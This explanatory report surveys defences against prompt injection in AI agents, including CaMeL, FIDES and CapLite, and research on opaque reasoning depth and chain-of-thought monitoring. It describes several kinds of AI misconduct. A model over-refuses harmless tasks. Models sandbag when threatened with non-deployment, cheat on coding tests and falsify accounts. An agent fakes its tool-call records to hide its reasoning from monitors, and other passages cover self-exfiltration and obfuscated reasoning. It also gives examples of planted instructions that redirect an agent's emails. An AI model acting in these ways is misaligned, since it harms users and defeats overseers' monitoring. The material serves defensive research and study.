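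Engineers can also add a check at each interface. They can have the parts sign their messages, so that an outsider cannot insert new ones, and compare the camera's position estimate with the distance the wheels have turned. An end-to-end network has no labelled position estimate to check this way.

Robot foundation models, large networks trained to carry out many tasks, give attackers two kinds of entry point. With the robot-arm network π₀.₅, for example, an attacker could try to alter the camera images or the written instruction. Writing on a parcel might even act as an instruction, because the network processes pictures and words together. Such writing could not switch off Wilkinson and colleagues' collision filter, which relies on depth sensors, but the filter would not stop the arm from loading the wrong parcel.

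### Why planted text works

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in data that an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey it as an instruction. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on language-model agents, lists many places where attackers can plant text or code: web pages, emails, search indexes, tool results, stored memory, messages from other agents, and plug-ins. An instruction planted in a web page normally affects one session, while one that reaches the agent's memory or search index can affect later sessions too. The software around the model also has ordinary bugs. One study described in the survey found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code, spread across 11 agent frameworks.

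Fixing such bugs would not stop prompt injection, because the model receives the user's request and the contents of emails as one continuous text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate input for data, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow instructions in one part of a text while ignoring those in another.

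Rules on tool calls limit the damage, but they often allow an action no matter who asked for it. If the assistant may email colleagues, a rule that checks only the recipient will also allow an email prompted by a planted instruction. Preventing this requires recording where each decision and value came from.

### An email assistant under CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps such a record. Suppose a user writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. Its name and his address are in the notes." CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

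1. A *privileged model* reads the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program and fetches the notes.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address. The interpreter stores them as variables, and the privileged model never sees their contents.
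4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags. The interpreter then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose an outsider has planted an instruction in the notes to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the program has no step that forwards the mailbox. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return wrong values.

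The model that reads the notes could still give the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then follow the planned steps exactly and send the document to the attacker. The CaMeL paper points out this weakness in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, the address is tagged as coming from the notes, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will stop the email or ask the user. The table compares the two designs, assuming that CaMeL's policy also checks who may read the document.

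| What the attacker wants | Two models without tags | CaMeL with such a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole mailbox | Prevented | Prevented |
| Send the document to an outsider | Possible | Refused, or the user decides |
| Send Bob a different document | Possible | Refused if Bob may not read it |
| Falsify a summary of the notes | Possible | Possible |
| Stop the task from succeeding | Possible | Possible |

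CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing good policies and on users reading its approval requests. Users who get many requests may start to approve them all.

Because the privileged model finishes the program before anyone reads the notes, a verifier can also check the program in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a graph of possible steps and uses a model checker to test rules about their order. One rule requires a computer-security assistant to get approval before it disconnects a machine from the network. If a program breaks the rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, which the privileged model uses to repair the program. The check allows for a loop repeating any number of times, so it can reject some safe programs.

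### How many tasks CaMeL completes

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that one agent divides among four others. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the attackers' success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent.

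These agents had no policies on their tool calls, so the figures show only how much keeping untrusted data away from planning reduces an agent's usefulness. Policies can reduce it much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found that switching policies on halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, which lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, completed 59.

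The losses arise partly because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the program could not otherwise extract the right fields. Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because many more things can happen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for such tasks contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Programs for AgentDojo, a common benchmark of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks, contained about five calls and four branches.

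### Labels that change as the agent reads

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model keep planning as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. For a value c calculated from a and b, the rules are:

- c is trusted only if both a and b are trusted.
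- readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b).

If Ana and Bob may read a file, and Bob and Carla may read an email, only Bob may read a summary of both. The planning model's context (everything it has read so far) has labels too. One untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and a policy can then forbid consequential actions such as payments.

An ordinary agent would soon lose most of its tools under such a policy. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. Some tasks depend on the content of the text. For example, a user may ask the assistant to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting. A quarantined model then reads the email and can return only "yes" or "no" to the planning model. A planted instruction could change the answer, but one yes or no cannot carry a new command. An attacker who controls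 ten such answers can choose among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, all of which lead to actions the planning model had already considered.

With GPT-4o as the model, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. FIDES prevented every attack when its policies were on, not counting three cases that Costa and colleagues considered harmless or wrongly scored. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column covers tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

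| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Share that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

FIDES reduced task completion most in banking and messaging, where many tasks depend on data. In some banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. The policy blocks these tasks on purpose, because the harness cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. A better model would not help with these tasks, but it does help with those the policy allows. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41 to 68 per cent.

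### Building narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes, under one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs:

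- *Action selector*: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- *Plan, then execute*: the model fixes its tool calls before reading any data. A planted instruction in a calendar can change the text of an email about today's schedule, but cannot add another email.
- *Map-reduce*: a separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can then get only itself misclassified.
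- *Dual model*: a privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads.
- *Code, then execute*: the privileged model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL.
- *Context minimisation*: the harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply. This helps when the request itself may contain an attack, for example because the user copied it from a website.

These designs differ in how much they leave to the model. Several newer systems also ask the model to write its own security rules, which means those rules have to be trusted too. In Progent the model writes permissions, in IPIGuard a graph of tool calls, and in DRIFT a list of constraints. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach with 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. The table gives averages across the models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes,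 and their number largely determines the cost.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
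| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Attacks got through when a model wrote bad permissions, whereas a bad CaMeL program usually caused the task to fail instead. One model failed to produce a working program in 68 per cent of runs.

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses a fixed program to derive the rules from the tool descriptions. Before it reads any data, the model commits to every action that changes something. The harness then carries out an action only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. In the example with Bob, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the address, because the request did not state it. An attacker can still influence the wording of a message or the agent's final answer. CapLite completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent, mostly because the small models planned badly. In 43 per cent of its failures without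 an attack, the plan left out a necessary action.

### Leaks that tags miss

A system that tags only the values it handles can miss information that the program reveals through its choices. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL. Suppose a customer's bank balance is secret, and a program uses two variables, A and B, which both start as "true" and public:

1. If the balance is above a threshold, set A to "false".
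2. If A is "true", set B to "false".
3. If B is "true", send an email.

When the balance is high, step 1 changes A and tags it as secret. Step 2 then does nothing, so B stays "true" with its public tag, and CaMeL allows the email. When the balance is low, B becomes "false" and the program sends nothing. Anyone who sees whether the email arrives learns whether the balance is high. An attacker cannot add these lines to the program, but CaMeL's tags would not prevent the leak if the privileged model happened to write them.

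Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that prevents such leaks. They proved that it has a property called *noninterference*. If two runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs have the same probabilities, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem gives the same guarantee for untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. They checked the proof in Lean, and it covers the interpreter that runs the agent, including any code that the language model writes. Developers can override a label, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

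An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But tracking labels can slow an agent down considerably. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle for agents that have to respond quickly.

### What filters and training achieve

Developers can instead train the model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter to detect them. The agent keeps all its abilities, and the results have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, and in 2.09 per cent when Anthropic added safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the next model, Claude Opus 5,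 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test that gave attackers 15 attempts, their success rate fell from 5.5 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent with Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test.

A low success rate per attempt is still a problem when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.09 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. Even if future attacks resemble those in the test, finding no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

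Attackers will probably find new methods, as they did in Go. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL. They warn that this may be due to the particular attacks in the benchmark, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model included in large tests. Training can also have side effects. Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a test of prompt injection.

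Training and filters are most useful where separation cannot help, such as when a planted instruction makes the agent write a false summary. For a payment or a deletion, checking where the request came from gives much stronger evidence of safety, because the check does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

### When extra parts make an agent easier to attack

A new tool can give an attacker a place to plant text, a way to do harm, or both. An ordinary agent with five tools that read outside data and four that act on the world has 20 routes (5 × 4) from planted text to an action. Adding one tool of each kind raises this to 30. Under CaMeL, planted text can affect only the tool calls in the program for the current request.

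Splitting an agent into several can also undo the protections each one has. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each running under CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent had them summarised. Neither agent's privileged model read the records. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction. That model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

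Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Suppose an agent can call other agents as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass on what they receive. Then some user request will let untrusted data decide which tools the group calls, even if every agent is secure by itself. An agent's memory can cause the same failure. If the assistant saves a note from an outsider's email without its tags, it may treat the note as trusted the next day.

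The proposed remedy gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the tags stay attached to the data. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The change also reduced the share of professional tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

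## How much can a model reason without writing it down?

A standard language model can do only a limited number of calculation steps in a row before it has to write something, so long reasoning must pass through its text. A monitor that tries to work out why an agent chose an action depends mostly on that text. Some newer designs allow much longer reasoning without writing, and researchers can estimate the increase before the model is trained.

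### Why long reasoning passes through the text

A transformer writes one token at a time. To choose each token, the model passes a list of numbers for each position in the text up through a stack of layers. At each layer, the calculation for a position can also use results from lower layers at earlier positions. Information can therefore move up the stack and forwards along the text, but not down the stack. The top layer produces the next token, which the model adds to the text before starting again at the bottom layer.

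Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model can pass a result from a high layer to a lower one only by writing a token. Suppose the office assistant must find who can approve a payment while many managers are away. The staff directory names a deputy for each person, and the assistant has to follow a chain of 100 of these links. If each link takes one layer and the model has 26 layers, it can follow at most 26 links before it has to write down a name.

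Some tasks have shortcuts. To follow a chain of 100 deputies, the model could work out everyone's deputy's deputy at the same time, then keep doubling the distance, and finish in seven rounds. Theorists widely believe that other tasks have no such shortcut. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), these include a general form of planning in which actions have uncertain results.

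Models also write down reasoning that they could do silently. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a weaker basis for monitoring, because training could remove it. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company, probably require long reasoning, but call this an open question.

A token also carries little information. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model computes that choice from a list of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, which can hold about a thousand times as much. A developer who wants a more capable model therefore has a reason to let it pass the whole list to its next step.

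### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure a model's capacity for unwritten reasoning by its *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. Each step in the chain is an operation on two numbers, such as an addition, or a simple function of one number, such as ReLU. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

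Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights (1 step) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- The second hidden layer multiplies four values by its weights (1), adds them (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by its weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

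The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. It could be lower, because the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model count as shallow.

For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat every token as readable, so each chain ends when the model writes one. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, a position can look back over at most 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps. The other four can read the whole text, and each contributes 151 + 2 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens. With 48 more steps at the start and end, the bound is

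4,370 + 8 log₂ T.

At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490 steps. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the bound is 11,662. That is only 2.6 times as high, although the model has about 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds just eight steps to the smaller model's bound.

The effect of *mixture-of-experts* designs, in which each token uses only a few of the many blocks in a layer, is less clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates bounds on depth automatically, though its results are about 28 per cent higher than bounds calculated by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that such designs are probably shallower, but their example had only 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B, and they calculated its depth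 for a much shorter text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program on the newer Gemma 4 models and found the opposite. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the conventional one with 31 billion.

### Designs that let reasoning bypass the text

The table shows how the depth bound grows in five designs, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list of numbers at each position, and N the number of unwritten thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

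| Design | Opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable route |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | Up the layers once |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | Up the layers and along the whole text |
| Continuous latent reasoning | N × L(log T + log D) | Up the layers once for each thought |
| Unreadable persistent memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Through stored data, from one session to the next |
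| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | About the same as one pass | One revision of the text |

In *continuous latent reasoning*, used by Meta's COCONUT method, the model feeds its final list of numbers back into the bottom layer instead of choosing a token. Because these thoughts produce nothing readable, 1,000 of them in a row would raise the bound for a model like Gemma 3 1B to 1,000 × 4,490, or about 4.5 million. Writing 1,000 ordinary tokens allows about the same total amount of step-by-step calculation but leaves the bound at 4,490, because people can read each token.

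A model can also write normal text while doing most of its reasoning outside that text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine each written token with the final list of numbers from the previous step and feed both back into the model. This adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for each token. Developers can train a model normally and add the feedback late, for example in the last quarter of training. Billion-parameter models with this feedback performed about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the method by also passing on results from inside the layers.

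Wang and colleagues' design greatly increases the opaque depth of writing a text, because a chain of calculation no longer has to pass through the tokens. They note that it doesn't increase the total depth. A monitor would still see ordinary sentences, but the model could do long reasoning that never appears in them.

### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer*, or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. It has three parts:

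- The prelude P, with two layers, turns the text x into lists of numbers, e = P(x).
- The core R, with four layers, runs r times. It starts from random numbers s₀ and calculates sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) each time.
- The coda C, with two layers, calculates the probabilities of the next token from the last result, sᵣ.

The model has eight layers, but four of them repeat r times, so a token effectively passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 when r = 32. Geiping and colleagues varied r at random during training so that the finished model could run with different numbers of loops. Extra loops helped more with school mathematics problems than with simple science questions. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports a similar pattern from earlier research, in which looped models nearly matched deeper ones on reasoning but not on memorisation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains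 that extra loops increase delay and memory use, because each one takes another full pass through the repeated layers and normally needs its own stored results.

Running layers in a loop a fixed number of times multiplies the opaque depth by a fixed factor. With 32 loops, Geiping and colleagues' model is about 16.5 times as deep as with one (132 layers instead of 8). The number of tokens the model writes doesn't change this factor, because the loops start over for each new token. Under continuous latent reasoning, by contrast, each extra thought adds another full pass through the model to the opaque depth.

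This limit disappears if the loops share their stored results to save memory. An early loop for a new token can then read what a late loop calculated for the previous token. Information returns to an earlier stage without passing through the text, so the opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A looped model's opaque depth therefore depends on how it stores its results as well as how many loops it runs.

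Arike (2026) argues in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, and OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The larger worry is that a developer may be able to increase the number of loops easily after training, though it is unclear whether this would be worthwhile. Geiping and colleagues' model can use 64 loops, but Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest looped model in Arike's survey of published research, uses two.

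Even a modest limit on depth may offer little protection. Arike quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who says experts on circuit complexity told him that limiting depth is useful only if the limit is very low.

Monitors might try to read the loops directly, but there is little evidence yet that this works. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes revealed how to earn the reward. Probes like those used on the Sokoban network scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes that used only the input and probes on the model before this training. The perfect scores were therefore no evidence that the probes had detected any reasoning in the loops.

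### A rule for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to whoever makes the calculation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. They work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, which also wants companies to publish how they identify designs that could hide reasoning. Under their rule, a point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

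- Training on human material, such as text, code or images, has given the model's outputs at that point their initial meaning.
- The model can output only symbols that got their meaning in this way, apart from a few with a defined purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the symbols as another kind of data, for example as a code for its internal numbers.

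They add that training must not work backwards from later steps through the outputs and adjust them as if they were internal numbers, because this could give the outputs meanings that no person would recognise.

The rule excludes some outputs that look like text. In one method, the model learns to reason with new tokens that have no human meaning. In another, the model feeds a weighted mixture of likely tokens back into itself instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not.

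The rule is lenient in another respect, because tokens still count as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning garbles the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that developers can calculate from the design and training plan before training the model.

They also count steps differently. A step can be any function of two 32-bit values, so several simple operations can merge into one. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is the same. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if the same counting method produced them. For a typical transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the new depth is roughly

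L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, d = 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900.

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years, if that pattern continues and developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year. Switching to latent reasoning could raise depth a thousandfold at once.

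Two recent models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 passes information along the text in a partly recurrent way, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a small, repetitive normalising calculation twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds about 12,200 steps in total. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition of depth.

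### A model that revises its whole answer

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, shows how much can depend on which points are treated as readable. It writes 256 tokens at a time, starting with random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position. That list is an average of the lists that represent each possible token, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

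Engels and colleagues calculated a bound on DiffusionGemma's depth under both assumptions. If people cannot read what passes between revisions, the bound is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they can, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The first bound is for all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth in practice may be about a third as large.

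To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the researchers kept only the tokens in the lists with a probability above 3 per cent. This did not reduce scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 per cent of them matched or resembled a token at the same position or nearby in the final text. Most of the information passed between revisions therefore seems to consist of guesses about the final text.

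DiffusionGemma's text was also about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's. However, the answers in those tests ran over many blocks. DiffusionGemma finishes each block before starting the next, so it reasons in order from block to block, much like a standard model. Its text might be less informative about reasoning that fits in a single block.

Within a block, the order of the words need not match the order of the reasoning. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain the answer, DiffusionGemma first wrote 9, then filled in the explanation and changed the answer to 8. A standard model could not have changed its answer after writing it. In another test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor that read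 only the final text would not see the 3, even though the answer depended on it.

Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because training on human material did not give its lists of numbers a clear meaning. They welcome research on reading such lists, but they doubt that reading them can fully replace written reasoning and expect it to become less effective for larger models. Engels and colleagues warn that their results may depend on how DiffusionGemma was trained, and that future models may use larger blocks and less readable lists. Their evidence supports the lower depth figure for DiffusionGemma, but developers would need to repeat the tests for the next model.

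### What a low depth leaves open

A model's depth limits how much it could reason silently, but it may use only part of that capacity. Redwood Research measured unwritten reasoning directly by testing how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, and found that this length has doubled roughly every year. Arike, who worked on the study, says that among open models the length doubled with only 1.3 times as many layers, though he has limited confidence in the exact figure. Small increases in depth may therefore matter more than their slow pace suggests.

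An agent may also need less hidden reasoning than it would take to work out a complete secret plan. Arike gives the example of an agent that fakes the record of its tool calls. Once it can do this, it could write its later reasoning inside the concealed calls, where the monitor would not see it. Depth also doesn't measure how many possibilities a model considers in parallel, or whether several agents exchange messages that people cannot read.

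Researchers can test whether text that looks readable contains the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking questions about how the model reached its answer and checking whether a reader can answer them from the text alone. They also suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase. If the model then performs worse, it may have relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. Paraphrasing can also lower performance for harmless reasons, so the test works better after the model has had some extra training on paraphrased text.

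Even clear text can mislead, because a model working on a hard task might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest silently, as Korbak and colleagues note. Training can encourage this by accident. Suppose a developer penalises the office assistant for unsafe-looking emails but never for its chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways the reasoning can still become less informative. The model may learn to make everything it writes look safe, including its reasoning. And because each token depends on those before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking email more likely, so training rewards both. This training would not change the assistant's opaque serial depth.

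## How well can today's agents be monitored?

A monitor that reads a language-model agent's reasoning as well as its actions can catch much of the misbehaviour that researchers provoke in tests. It does considerably worse when it sees only the actions, or when the agent writes little reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes less reasoning than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference is due to its looped architecture.

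### What a monitor reads

Suppose the office assistant fails to reconcile two sets of accounts and changes a figure in the spreadsheet so that the totals match. A monitor that reads only the assistant's actions could mistake the edit for an honest correction, but one that reads the chain of thought may find a sentence about forcing the totals to agree.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025:

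- An *action-only* monitor reads the tool calls, their results and the final answer.
- A *reasoning-only* monitor reads just the chain of thought. Its main use is to measure how informative the reasoning is.
- A *full* monitor reads everything, and is the kind that OpenAI generally uses in practice.

A program can check some rules, such as a ban on sending files to outsiders, exactly from a tool call. Developers need a language model only to judge rules that nobody has managed to write as a program, such as "do not falsify the accounts".

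### How to score a monitor

A monitor can fail by missing bad runs or by raising false alarms. Its *true positive rate* is the share of bad runs that it flags, and its *true negative rate* is the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. Guan and colleagues multiply the two:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags 90 per cent of bad runs and clears 80 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0.

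This score doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one. Two common measures, accuracy and F1, do depend on it. If one run in 100 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate but scores 0 here. F1 combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of bad runs and clears 99 per cent of good ones, its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs are bad but about 0.66 when one in 100 is. Its score here, the product of those two rates, is 0.98 in both cases.

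For the same reason, the score does not measure how much work the alarms create. If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, a monitor with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.8 would catch nine of them and raise 1,998 false alarms. A company would need a second, more careful check before alerting anyone.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the agent. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons honestly in French, watched by a monitor that doesn't understand French. Scores for two agents are therefore comparable only if the same monitor judged both.

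### Three types of test

To calculate a score, researchers have to know what the agent really did, and often why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes 13 evaluations of three types:

- *Intervention tests* change one thing in what the model reads. In one, the researchers tell the model that they will not deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then gets more questions wrong, the monitor has to find evidence that the warning was the reason.
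- *Process tests* use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. When the model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find signs of a valid method.
- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks where the result itself reveals something. If the model passes every test on an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

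An intervention test cannot determine the right verdict in a single case, because the model may not have known the answer. The researchers therefore compare many answers given with and without the warning. Either way, they tell the monitor that the model received the warning, so that the monitor cannot infer the right verdict from its own instructions.

### What the 2025 tests found

In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. Monitors that read all of these generally did best. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low in one test, which measured whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

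When the researchers let a monitor think for longer, its score rose faster if it could see the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. This helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's reply and not the new reasoning behind it, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

OpenAI studied the effect of model size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer can therefore improve monitorability by running a smaller model for longer, but this takes more compute and slightly lowers capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a *monitorability tax*. The evidence is fairly thin, because OpenAI trained each size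 only once and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, and increased it early on. Other researchers had seen the same early gain, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that it depends strongly on the training data and does not always appear.

All these scores come from artificial situations, which may not resemble misbehaviour in real use. OpenAI has made the evaluations easier for others to examine by releasing most of the datasets and the code that calculates the score (Guan et al., *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

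### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

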